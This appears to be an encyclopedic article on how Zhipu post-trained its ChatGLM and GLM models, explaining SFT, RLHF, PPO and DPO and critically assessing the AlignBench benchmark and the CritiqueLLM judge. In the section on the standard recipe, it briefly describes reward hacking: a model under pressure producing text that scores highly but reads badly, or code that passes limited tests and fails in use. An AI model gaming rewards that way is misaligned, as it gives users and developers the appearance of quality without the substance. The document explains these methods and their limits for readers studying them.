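# How Zhipu trained its ChatGLM and GLM models to follow people's intentions, 2023 to 2026

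## Zhipu, its first chat models and the steps of post-training

Zhipu is a Beijing company that develops the GLM (General Language Model) family of large language models, programs that learn to predict text and, after further training, can answer questions, write code and operate other software. It grew out of a Tsinghua University research group in 2019 and has used the name Z.ai abroad since 2025. Zhipu released its first chatbot, ChatGLM, in March 2023, three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and released GLM-5 in February 2026. In between, its researchers published a series of papers on post-training, the work of turning a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant or an agent. Few commercial developers have published as much on the subject. With these papers, readers can follow one company's progress from imitating example answers, through learning from human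 preferences, to training on long tasks with tools, and can examine where each method came from and how good the evidence is that it worked.

### The company and the university group

The Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) in Tsinghua's computer science department worked on organising knowledge long before it built chatbots. Tang Jie, a member of the group, created AMiner, a database of scientific papers and their authors, in 2006. He and his colleague Li Juanzi founded Zhipu in 2019, and Zhang Peng is its chief executive. Zhang (2023) reported a staff of over 400 in *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*. That year the company raised 2.5 billion yuan (about 350 million dollars) from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to listed companies. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong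 on 8 January 2026, before any other major Chinese language-model company did.

The laboratory and the company are hard to separate. Eighteen people signed the paper on GLM-130B, the group's first very large model. Sixteen gave Tsinghua as their affiliation and three gave Zhipu, with one person giving both. According to the author notes in *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), three of the Tsinghua authors did part of the work as interns at the company. Tang, a founder of the company, led the project from the university side with Yuxiao Dong. The source of the computing power did change. Dong (2023), in *ChatGLM*, thanked a supercomputing centre in Jinan for the training of GLM-130B and Zhipu for that of ChatGLM. Even so, NVIDIA, on its *chatglm3-6b* page, credits the third ChatGLM generation to Zhipu and KEG jointly. The arrangement probably explains why so much of the work was published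 as academic papers. It also means that the people who designed a method, the people who sold the model and the people who tested it were often colleagues.

### GLM-130B and what a base model cannot do

Most large language models learn by predicting the next word of a text from the words before it, but a model trained with the GLM method learns by filling in blanks. The training program replaces stretches of a passage with markers, and the model writes the missing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the remaining text on both sides of each gap. For GLM-130B, 30 percent of the passages in this exercise had short gaps, which averaged three tokens and together made up 15 percent of the passage. The other 70 percent had one long gap of random length at the end, which is close to ordinary next-word prediction. Zeng and colleagues trained the model, which has 130 billion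 parameters (adjustable numbers), on 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. Training ran from 6 May to 3 July 2022 on 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, and they chose the model's size so that it would fit on one such server. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of exam questions in many subjects, it beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by 0.9 points. The team also tested it for bias and toxic output, and released the weights (the trained parameters) in August 2022.

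Pre-training produced a base model, which continues text. Nothing in its training marks a request as something to carry out. *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* (Tang, 2023) gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. Without careful rewording, neither GPT-3 nor GLM-130B gave a satisfying answer. OpenAI had used the same request to show the fault in GPT-3, which replied with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction, because such a line often appears in a list of similar lines. GLM-130B had seen some instructions, since 5 percent of its pre-training tokens came from 74 datasets that earlier researchers had recast as prompts with answers. But these covered standard language-research tasks, such as comprehension and information extraction, in fixed templates, and prepared the model poorly for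 open-ended requests.

Zhipu calls this repair "alignment". *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the company's history of its models up to GLM-4, describes it as refining a model to fit human preferences, "such as understanding human intents, following instructions, and facilitating multi-turn dialogues". Elsewhere in AI research the word often refers to keeping a powerful system's goals compatible with those of its makers. In Zhipu's technical papers it mostly means making a model helpful, correct and pleasing to its users. Safety is a separate question, and the 2024 history lists "safety alignment" as one of several items of post-training. Tang also used the wider sense in his 2023 slides, where he asked, under the heading "superalignment", how to ensure that an AI smarter than people is safe for society. The research he showed there was CritiqueLLM, a model that grades other models'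 answers, and the result he gave was how well its grades agree with human ones.

### The standard recipe

OpenAI assembled the usual sequence of steps for InstructGPT in 2022. Tang presented it to audiences as a base model, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Chinese, he described the three stages as reading books, getting an education, and fitting into society.

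Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. People write good answers to a collection of requests, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of those answers. If $x$ is the request, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the example answer and $\pi_\theta$ the probability under the model, the quantity to bring down is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

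Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next word, as in pretraining, but on much better text. A few thousand examples can turn a base model into one that responds to users. But the loss doesn't weight tokens by importance, so a wrong date in an answer may raise it no more than a harmless change of wording. Good examples are also slow and expensive to write, whereas most people can quickly tell which of two answers they prefer.

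Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from such comparisons. Annotators see two answers to one request and pick the better. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its output replaced by a single number, to give the preferred answer $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_l$:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

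The function $\sigma$ turns a gap in scores into a probability. If one answer scores 1.4 and another 0.8, the gap is 0.6 and $\sigma(0.6)$ is about 0.65, so the reward model estimates a 65 percent chance that a person prefers the higher-scored answer. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is 0.44. If the annotator preferred the other answer, the loss is 1.04, and training narrows the gap and, if the disagreement persists, reverses it. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding ten points to every score would change neither the probability nor the loss. A score of 1.4 therefore has no meaning on its own, and scores for answers to two different requests are not strictly comparable.

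With a reward model in hand, the developer can let the language model write its own answers and push it towards those that score well. The danger is that the reward model is a rough copy of human taste, reliable only for answers like those it saw in training. A language model under enough pressure will find text that scores high and reads badly. The usual defence is a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the model drifts from its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after SFT:

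$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The average of this logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which gives the term its name. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.3 points, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Raising $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, which limits how much it can improve but also makes it less likely to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

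The algorithm that most often does the pushing is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round the model generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and a further network, the value model, estimates what score to expect from each point in an answer onwards. The difference between what happened and what the value model expected is the advantage $A_t$ of the token at position $t$: positive if the answer turned out better than expected, negative if worse. PPO then raises or lowers the probability of that token, within a limit. If $\rho_t$ is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model generated the answer, PPO maximises

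$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where "clip" cuts $\rho_t$ off at the two bounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token from a good answer brings no further benefit once its probability has risen by a fifth, so no single batch can drag the model far. The price of PPO is complexity. A full setup holds four large networks at once (the model in training, its frozen starting version, the reward model and the value model) and has to generate fresh text all the time, which is slow.

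Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023, does away with most of that machinery. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises reward minus KL penalty has an exact form: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, the same equation gives the reward in terms of probabilities,

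$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. That factor depends only on the request, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

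The language model now serves as its own reward model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer twenty times as likely and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, the implied gap in reward is again 0.6, and the implied chance of preference is 65 percent. DPO needs only two networks and no text generation during training, but the model learns from a fixed set of pairs, which may not resemble the mistakes it makes by the end of training. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, it can also fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer becomes less likely faster.

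Rejection sampling is simpler than either. The model writes several answers to each request, and the developer keeps those that pass a test and uses them for ordinary fine-tuning. A model that solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten has about a 57 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution in eight tries, so sampling can yield good examples that nobody had to write. However, the model doesn't learn from the failed answers, which are discarded, and the method produces no examples for problems the model never solves.

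All of these methods need a way to judge which answers are good, and human annotators are slow. One substitute is a model judge, a language model that grades or compares answers according to written instructions. A model judge can assess thousands of answers in an hour, but it tends to favour long answers, the answer presented first, and text in its own style. A high grade from a judge is therefore weak evidence of quality when the same judge also supplied the training signal.

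The other substitute is a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the answer. For a mathematics problem, the reward can be 1 if the final number matches the known result and 0 otherwise. For code, it can depend on whether the program passes its unit tests. Polite phrasing can't raise the reward for a wrong number, but a model can still be rewarded for reaching the right number by bad reasoning, or for writing code that passes limited tests and fails in use. Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no correct answer to check against.

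### ChatGLM and its successors

The Tsinghua group had begun instruction tuning on GLM-130B before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By their own account, ChatGPT gave them further reason to go on to SFT and RLHF. In *ChatGLM*, another set of slides from 2023, Tang outlined a route to the new chatbot and noted that it used the evolution of the GPT-3.5 series as its reference. The route began with more training on program code to strengthen logic, followed by supervised fine-tuning for what the slide calls intent alignment, and then RLHF for dialogue. In *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, Dong (2023) included an intermediate model, InstructGLM, which had gone through SFT. Dong gave its pre-training as more than 600 billion tokens, 50% more than GLM-130B had been trained on at its release.

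ChatGLM-130B went online in a test version on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. Its weights stayed private. In the group's own tests, which Tang reported, ChatGLM averaged 0.57 on MMLU against 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which he described as 81 percent of ChatGPT's level. Guessing inflates that figure, since it alone scores about 0.25 on a test with four options per question. Counting only points above that baseline, ChatGLM reached 71 percent of GPT-3.5-turbo's score. Elsewhere in their talks, Tang and Dong said ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed that Chinese research on large models was still a generation behind.

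On the same day, the group released the weights of a smaller model, ChatGLM-6B, which made the ChatGLM name known. It has 6.2 billion parameters and was pre-trained on about a trillion tokens of Chinese and English. According to THUDM's *ChatGLM-6B* model card, the compressed model can run on a consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. (THUDM was the Tsinghua group's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where its models now appear under zai-org.) The compression method, INT4 quantization, stores each parameter in four bits instead of the usual sixteen. This reduces the memory needed for the parameters from more than 12 gigabytes to about 3, leaving the rest for the conversation. Someone with a gaming computer could therefore run a Chinese-speaking chatbot at home without an account or sending anything to a company.

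THUDM released the code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It released the weights under its own terms, which were more restrictive than a strictly open-source licence but allowed free academic research, and free commercial use once the user had filled in a questionnaire. The terms for ChatGLM2-6B, the next version, changed during 2023. In July Dong told an audience that commercial use required the group's official written permission, but according to the current model card, users need only fill in the questionnaire.

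ChatGLM-6B reached the top of GitHub's list of trending projects within two days of its release. Dong counted 2 million downloads from Hugging Face by 25 May 2023, and his July slides give 3 million by 23 June, along with 880,000 for ChatGLM2-6B in its first two weeks. A report that China's science ministry released that May ranked ChatGLM-6B first among the country's large models for open-source influence. The larger totals are inconsistent. In late 2023 Tang credited ChatGLM-6B with over 10 million downloads and over 50,000 GitHub stars, the site's form of bookmark. But another of his slides lists 35,471 stars for the group's most popular project, and Zeng and colleagues give the 10 million as the year's total for all the open models, including those for code and web search. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people used the models, because automatic scripts often fetch the files.

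Two more generations followed at intervals of three to four months, each pre-trained from scratch. The second generation, ChatGLM2-6B, increased the amount of text the base model could process at once from 2,000 tokens to 32,000, though dialogue training used 8,000. It ran 42 percent faster than the first, and a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory could now support a conversation of 8,000 tokens, up from 1,000. ChatGLM3-6B added code execution, simple agent tasks and function calling, in which the model writes a structured request that other software carries out. The group also released ChatGLM3-6B-Base, the model before its chat training, so outsiders could for the first time compare a ChatGLM model before and after that training.

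The scores below come from Zeng and colleagues. GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics word problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. The last row gives what the developers wrote about alignment on the three model cards. The cards for the two later generations are zai-org's *ChatGLM2-6B* and THUDM's *ChatGLM3-6B*.

| | ChatGLM-6B | ChatGLM2-6B | ChatGLM3-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
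| Release | 14 March 2023 | 25 June 2023 | 27 October 2023 |
| Pre-training tokens | about 1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | not stated |
| MMLU | 25.2 | 45.2 | 61.4 (base model) |
| GSM8K | 1.5 | 25.9 | 72.3 (base model) |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 9.8 | 58.5 (base model) |
| Alignment, as described on the card | SFT, "feedback bootstrap", RLHF | "human preference alignment training" | no description |

The pre-training data changed with every generation, and the figures in the last column belong to a model that had not yet had its chat training, so the rise in these scores should not be read as a success of alignment. In the text around the table, Zeng and colleagues write that ChatGLM2-6B improved on its predecessor by 23 percent on MMLU and 571 percent on GSM8K, but in the table the MMLU score rises by 79 percent and the GSM8K score is seventeen times as high. The two sets of figures cannot come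 from the same measurements. The earlier model's MMLU score of 25.2 is what guessing would give, and a chatbot that could hold a sensible conversation in two languages had presumably learned more than that. Small chat models of that period could score very differently depending on how the tester posed the question.

Accounts of how ChatGLM-6B was aligned differ. THUDM listed supervised fine-tuning, "feedback bootstrap" and RLHF on the model card, without explaining what feedback bootstrap was. Tang labelled the model "SFT + RLHF" in his slides. But Dong wrote only "+SFT" beside it on the timeline in his July talk, and a year later Zeng and colleagues described its pre-training as "supplemented mostly by SFT". They write that the team performed SFT on the larger ChatGLM-130B while starting to examine how to apply RLHF effectively. The later account is more credible because Zeng and colleagues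 could look back on the whole history, and in 2024 they had less reason to claim a method like ChatGPT's than a team launching a rival in March 2023. The word "mostly" leaves room for some reinforcement learning, but the first ChatGLM does not demonstrate that RLHF worked at Zhipu.

Zeng and colleagues report that the developers of the first-generation model wrote most of the example requests and answers themselves. Later generations used in-house annotation and data bought from other companies, and annotators scored answers for safety, factuality, relevance, helpfulness and general preference. The team came to believe that real human prompts and conversations were vital to the quality of SFT, and that examples from templates or other models could not replace them. They credit RLHF with fixing more specific faults, including needless refusals, answers that mix Chinese and English, and incoherence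 over several turns. These claims are plausible, but the 2024 history includes no experiments to support them, and the team left the details to separate papers.

The three model cards do not include the number of examples or comparisons, the accuracy of any reward model or the settings for any reinforcement learning run. They also do not compare the same model before and after alignment, so a user who downloaded ChatGLM in 2023 could not tell from the card what alignment had contributed. Zhipu supplied much of this information in April 2024 in a separate paper, *ChatGLM-RLHF*, which Zeng and colleagues list as the account of how the company applied PPO and DPO to its models. *ChatGLM-RLHF* compares ChatGLM after SFT with ChatGLM after RLHF.

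## AlignBench, a Chinese test of helpfulness (November 2023)

To measure the effect of preference training, a developer needs a test on which that training can change the score. The main Chinese exams for language models in 2023, C-Eval (13,948 questions) and CMMLU (11,528), were unsuitable. They took multiple-choice questions from exams and textbooks and counted the correct answers. A base model can do well in this format because it only has to continue a question and four options with A, B, C or D, and whether it picks the right letter depends mainly on what it learned in pre-training. ChatGLM3-6B-Base scored far above guessing on MMLU, the English equivalent, before any chat training. Yet a base model may still answer a request with more requests.

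In *AlignBench*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023) concluded that these exams hardly distinguish an aligned model from a base model. Their alternative has 683 questions in Chinese. The model under test writes a full answer to each, and a model judge, originally GPT-4, grades the answer from 1 to 10. Two English tests already worked in a similar way. AlpacaEval had a judge compare answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model. MT-Bench had a judge explain its view of an answer before grading it, but it had only 80 questions and used the same instructions for every kind of task. AlignBench is in large part a Chinese MT-Bench with more questions, a reference answer for each, and criteria that vary with the task. Six of its seventeen authors worked on it as interns at Zhipu.

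### Questions and reference answers

The questions come from chatglm.cn, the public chat service for ChatGLM, and researchers added some harder problems. The team kept requests that set a definite task, were clearly worded and looked difficult for most models. It sorted them into eight categories, from basic language tasks such as translation and information extraction to role play, where the user asks the model to play a celebrity, a relative or a pet.

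Every question has a reference answer. In a trial, annotators found the questions too hard to answer from scratch, so GPT-4 drafted the answers and the annotators checked and corrected them. Some errors remained. For a question about which country bordering China has the highest GDP, the reference answer was Japan, which has no land border with China. When a model correctly answered India, the GPT-4 judge marked it down for a factual error, although GPT-4 itself answered India when asked directly. For the 2024 conference version of the benchmark, annotators added quotations from web pages they considered reliable, with the addresses, to each question that depends on factual knowledge, which makes such mistakes easier to find.

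Finally, the team filtered the questions for difficulty. GPT-3.5-turbo, a ChatGLM model and Sparkdesk (a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek) answered them, GPT-4 graded the answers, and the team removed the half of the questions with the highest average scores. AlignBench therefore over-represents requests that these three models handled badly in 2023, and an average score on it is a poor measure of how often a model satisfies an ordinary user. The filter probably also put the three models and closely related ones at a slight disadvantage against competitors with different weaknesses.

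### From an answer to a score

The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It is instructed to compare the two answers, discuss and score the model's answer on each of four or five dimensions, and then give an overall score. Factual correctness and user satisfaction apply to every task and are supposed to dominate the result. The other dimensions depend on the task category.

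| Category | Questions | Share of overall score | Further dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 112 | 25% | logical coherence, completeness |
| Logical reasoning | 92 | 25% | logical coherence, completeness |
| Professional knowledge | 124 | 8.3% | clarity, completeness |
| Role play | 116 | 8.3% | logical coherence, creativity, richness |
| Writing | 75 | 8.3% | logical coherence, creativity, richness |
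| Fundamental language tasks | 68 | 8.3% | clarity, completeness |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | 58 | 8.3% | clarity, completeness |
| Open-ended questions | 38 | 8.3% | fairness and responsibility, creativity |

Written rules tie the overall score to the reference answer, which counts as an 8. An answer of similar quality gets 7 or 8, and only one that clearly surpasses the reference gets 9 or 10. An answer that broadly meets the request but is weak on some dimensions gets 5 or 6. A harmless answer of low quality gets 3 or 4. Anything irrelevant, fundamentally wrong or harmful must get 1 or 2. AlignBench covers safety almost only through that last rule and the "fairness and responsibility" dimension. Setting the reference at 8 was meant to stop the judge from being too generous. Liu and colleagues found that the judge gave far fewer 9s and 10s with the rules, in line with human graders.

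Grading each answer on its own also saves work. Seventeen models answering 683 questions produce 11,611 answers to grade, whereas comparing every pair of models on every question would take 92,888 comparisons. The judge sees only one answer at a time, so it can't favour whichever comes first.

A model's overall score is the average of its reasoning score and its language score. The reasoning score is the average of mathematics and logic, and the language score is the average of the other six categories. For example, chatglm-turbo, one of the models that Zhipu sold over the internet, scored 4.74 in mathematics and 5.26 in logic, which gives 5.00 for reasoning. Its six language scores average 7.49. The average of 5.00 and 7.49 is 6.245, which Liu and colleagues report as 6.24.

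This formula gives half the weight to the 204 reasoning questions, which make up 30 percent of the 683. A single logic question counts about four times as much as one on professional knowledge. If every question counted equally, chatglm-turbo would score 6.71. The choice is defensible because models differed most in reasoning, but a developer can raise the overall score considerably by improving a model's mathematics without changing how it writes or converses.

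### How far GPT-4 agreed with people

To test GPT-4 as a judge, the team collected eight models' answers to 400 of the questions and had experienced annotators grade all 3,200 answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4 then graded the same answers using three different prompts: a slightly modified Chinese translation of the MT-Bench prompt, a prompt with the scoring rules, and the full AlignBench prompt with rules and dimensions.

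| Agreement with human graders | Translated MT-Bench prompt | With scoring rules | With rules and dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a question | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.638 |
| Correlation between model averages | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Agreement on which of two answers is better | 0.751 | 0.724 | 0.753 |

The first row shows the correlation between human and machine scores across the eight answers to each question, averaged over all questions. The third row excludes pairs that people scored equally.

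The gain over MT-Bench is small, and in the third row it is only two extra agreements per thousand pairs. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so 400 questions yield at most 11,200. Even if all of those pairs counted and were independent, an agreement rate of 75 percent would vary by about 0.4 points by chance, which is more than the gain. Adding the scoring rules alone lowered agreement, and adding the dimensions did little more than restore it. In writing, where separate criteria for creativity and richness ought to help most, the full prompt did slightly worse than the translated one on both measures. Correlation within questions improved more consistently, in seven of the eight categories, but only by 0.02. GPT-4 was already a fairly good judge of Chinese answers with the translated MT-Bench instructions, and that accounts for most of AlignBench's reliability.

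The near-perfect correlation between model averages is limited evidence that the judge is accurate, because the eight models ranged from GPT-4 to a 7-billion-parameter Llama with extra Chinese training. Errors on single answers largely cancel over 400 questions, and almost any sensible judge would rank such a group correctly. Telling whether a recent change improved a model is much harder. The human graders also saw the reference answers and were told to use them, so where a reference was wrong, people and machine could agree on the wrong grade.

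There is better evidence for the explanations. For 500 answers, annotators compared the comments that GPT-4 wrote under the different prompts, judging whether they were reasonable, readable and consistent with the score. They preferred comments from the full prompt to those from the MT-Bench prompt 217 times and the reverse 155 times, with 94 ties. The full prompt therefore won 58.3 percent of the decided comparisons, or 47 percent of the 466 in the published count. The guidelines asked for well-organised and detailed comments, which favours a prompt that makes the judge go through a list of dimensions. Still, the improvement is useful to a developer who wants to know why an answer failed.

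### CritiqueLLM, a cheaper judge

GPT-4 was expensive, and Chinese developers depended on OpenAI for access to it. Zhipu and its university partners therefore trained a substitute alongside the benchmark. In *CritiqueLLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ChatGLM2 models with 6, 12 and 66 billion parameters to critique an answer and then score it. Tang presented CritiqueLLM in his slides under the heading of superalignment.

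CritiqueLLM's training data came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, which makes it a case of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The team collected 706 public questions and sorted them into the AlignBench categories. ChatGPT wrote about 260,000 variations, which the team cut to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates and balancing difficulty and subject. Ten models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and two versions of ChatGLM, answered these questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers in two turns. In the first, it compared each answer with a reference under detailed criteria. In the second, it rewrote its critique without mentioning the reference and could change the score by at most one point. The team added the second turn because GPT-4 put most answers near the top or bottom of the scale when asked to grade without a reference. This produced 8,865 training examples, none of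 them graded by people. The team used them to train one critic to work with references and another to work without.

On 250 AlignBench questions, the 66-billion-parameter critic's within-question correlation with human scores was 0.591 when it had reference answers, against 0.629 for GPT-4. That is 94 percent of GPT-4's figure, close to the "95% of GPT-4's evaluation ability" that Liu and colleagues claim. The 12-billion version reached 0.512 and the smallest 0.434, compared with only 0.194 for ChatGLM2-6B before this training, using the same prompt. Without reference answers, the largest critic fell to 0.428 and GPT-4 to 0.503. This drop matters when a critic is used in training, because most real requests come without a correct answer.

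Ke and colleagues also tested whether critiques could help a model improve its answers. ChatGPT answered questions, then revised its answers after receiving a critique, and GPT-4 graded both versions. CritiqueLLM's critiques raised the average score from 6.37 to 6.53, slightly more than GPT-4's did (6.45), while ChatGPT's critiques of its own answers lowered it to 6.26. The largest gains were in professional knowledge (0.69 points) and open questions (0.58). But logic scores fell from 5.35 to 4.48 with CritiqueLLM's critiques and to 4.35 with GPT-4's. Some of CritiqueLLM's comments on the reasoning were misleading.

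### Seventeen models under two judges

Liu and colleagues graded 17 models with both judges. The table orders them by the overall score from GPT-4.

| Model | Reasoning (GPT-4) | Language (GPT-4) | Overall (GPT-4) | Overall (CritiqueLLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 7.73 | 8.29 | 8.01 | 7.58 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 7.47 | 7.59 | 7.53 | 6.83 |
| chatglm-turbo | 5.00 | 7.49 | 6.24 | 6.36 |
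| erniebot-3.5 | 5.15 | 7.13 | 6.14 | 5.91 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 5.35 | 6.82 | 6.08 | 5.68 |
| chatglm-pro | 4.65 | 7.01 | 5.83 | 5.73 |
| spark_desk_v2 | 4.73 | 6.76 | 5.74 | 5.51 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 4.81 | 6.63 | 5.72 | 5.41 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 3.92 | 6.59 | 5.25 | 5.26 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 3.85 | 6.10 | 4.97 | 5.01 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 3.66 | 6.28 | 4.97 | 5.05 |
| InternLM-20B | 3.66 | 6.26 | 4.96 | 4.97 |
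| Qwen-7B-Chat | 3.73 | 6.09 | 4.91 | 4.74 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 3.39 | 5.58 | 4.48 | 4.57 |
| InternLM-Chat-7B | 2.56 | 4.75 | 3.65 | 3.24 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 2.68 | 4.46 | 3.57 | 3.44 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chinese-Chat | 2.47 | 4.23 | 3.35 | 3.14 |

OpenAI's two GPT-4 models led by a wide margin, mostly because of their reasoning scores, which were both above 7.4, while no Chinese model scored above 5.2. The best Chinese models were close to the older GPT-4 in language. Baidu's erniebot came first in advanced Chinese understanding with 7.60, ahead of the newer GPT-4 with 7.33.

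Liu and colleagues conclude that some Chinese models had matched or marginally surpassed GPT-3.5-turbo. The evidence supports only the claim that they matched it. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, a reasonable guess for a ten-point scale, each model's overall score has a standard error of about 0.1. The 0.16-point gap between chatglm-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo could then easily be due to chance, and the order of the three models around 4.97 is meaningless.

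### Who drafts, who judges and who competes

AlignBench used GPT-4 to grade the answers that decided which questions were kept, to draft the reference answers, and to judge the results. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested. Answers that resemble GPT-4's would probably score higher when a judge from the same model family compares them with references GPT-4 drafted. To limit this bias, Liu and colleagues rely on human corrections to the references and on agreement with human graders. They also warn, in the captions to both sets of scores, that the judges tend to favour models like themselves.

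Ke and colleagues measured the effect. On average, people scored GPT-4's answers 1.77 points above those of three ChatGLM models. The gap was 2.14 points when GPT-4 was the judge, 1.54 with the 66-billion-parameter CritiqueLLM, which is built on ChatGLM, and only 0.84 with the 6-billion version, less than half the human figure. The human averages are as high as 6.55, so they must be on a different scale from the 1-to-5 marks in AlignBench's own validation. The conversion may account for a few tenths of a point, but it can't explain why the 6-billion version's gap is so far below the human one.

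The ranking shows the same tendency. When CritiqueLLM replaced GPT-4 as judge, the three OpenAI models lost 0.51 points on average, the ten models from other developers lost 0.16, and the four ChatGLM models gained 0.04. The lead of chatglm-turbo over GPT-3.5-turbo grew from 0.16 points to 0.68. These numbers alone don't show how much of the shift comes from a bias of GPT-4 towards OpenAI and how much from a bias of CritiqueLLM towards Zhipu, but a comparison between the two companies on AlignBench depends heavily on which of them supplied the judge.

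A related worry is that Zhipu's own models took part. Four of the 17 models are ChatGLMs, and the questions resemble those ChatGLM's users ask, which Zhipu had every reason to prepare its models for. But some choices worked against Zhipu. ChatGLM was one of the models whose failures determined which questions were kept. The heavy weight on reasoning also hurt chatglm-turbo, which would lead GPT-3.5-turbo by 0.30 if all questions counted equally. The team published the questions, the code and the models' answers, so a rival could repeat the test with another judge. However, any developer can now also train on the questions and their references, deliberately or not.

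Model judges also tend to give long answers higher scores. Liu and colleagues argue that scoring each dimension separately limits this bias, and give an example. A model had to integrate $x^n$ from 0 to 1, which gives $1/(n+1)$. It worked through five cases, got the first wrong, guessed a false general formula and "proved" it by induction. Under the MT-Bench prompt, GPT-4 gave this answer 7 points, praised the thought process and called the mistake small. Under the AlignBench prompt, it gave 2 for correctness, 2 for user satisfaction, 6 for coherence and 2 for completeness, and 3 overall. The 3 is a much more accurate grade, although the scoring rules called for no more than 2.

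One example is weak evidence, and Liu and colleagues give another that suggests the opposite. A model asked when the modern Olympics began answered 1896 and added that more than thirty countries had taken part, when the true number was 13. The reference contained only the year, so the judge couldn't check the addition and awarded 9 points for the extra background. Evidence from the web doesn't help with such additions if it covers only what is in the reference. The scores by dimension suggest that rewarding extra detail affects the ranking too. In correctness, Zhipu's chatglm-turbo (6.85) was slightly behind both GPT-3.5-turbo and erniebot (6.94 each). It was ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo by 0.9 points in richness, 0.7 in creativity and 0.4 in user satisfaction. Users may well have liked its fuller answers, but it did not rank third by being right more often. A proper test for length bias would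 have compared scores for short and long answers of equal quality, or adjusted the results for length.

### Later use

Researchers soon began using AlignBench. In the spring of 2024, Zhipu used it to compare ChatGLM before and after RLHF and to check whether training on mathematics had damaged a model's language ability. In June, *YuLan* (2024), the report on an open-source Chinese and English model, called it one of two commonly used tests of alignment, the other being AlpacaEval, which is in English. YuLan-Chat scored higher on AlignBench than every other model in the report's comparison. The same models did quite differently on the two tests, which is a good argument for having a Chinese one.

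Maintenance seems to have stopped soon afterwards. The public repository, THUDM's *AlignBench* (2023), was last changed on 16 August 2024 and had sixteen open issues by March 2025.

*COIG-P* (April 2025), which introduced about a million Chinese preference pairs for DPO, still used AlignBench as its main test. To save money, the developers replaced the GPT-4 judge with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Under the new judge, ChatGLM3-6B scored 3.46, down from 4.97 in 2023. Most of the fall was in language, which dropped from 6.10 to 3.80, while reasoning dropped from 3.85 to 3.13. GPT-4o scored 6.93, less than the much older gpt-4-0613 had scored when it judged its own answers. An AlignBench score therefore means little unless the judge is named, and scores from different judges shouldn't be compared directly.

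In 2025 the test could still separate models, at least below the top. With GPT-4o as the judge, scores ran from 3.46 for ChatGLM3-6B through 5.90 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to 6.80 for Qwen2.5-72B. At the top, Qwen2.5-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were within 0.35 points of each other. The judge's independence was again a problem, this time because GPT-4o was one of eight models whose scores decided which answers counted as better in the *COIG-P* training data, and it then judged whether training on those data had helped. The dataset's developers had also modelled the subjects of their training questions on AlignBench's categories. They report gains of 2 to 12 percent, which show that the models moved towards answers that such judges score highly. Human readers might put the improvement higher or lower.

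*COIG-P* appears to be the last prominent use of AlignBench as a main test, and it is hard to find one from 2026.

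## ChatGLM-RLHF, the production system for learning from preferences (April 2024)

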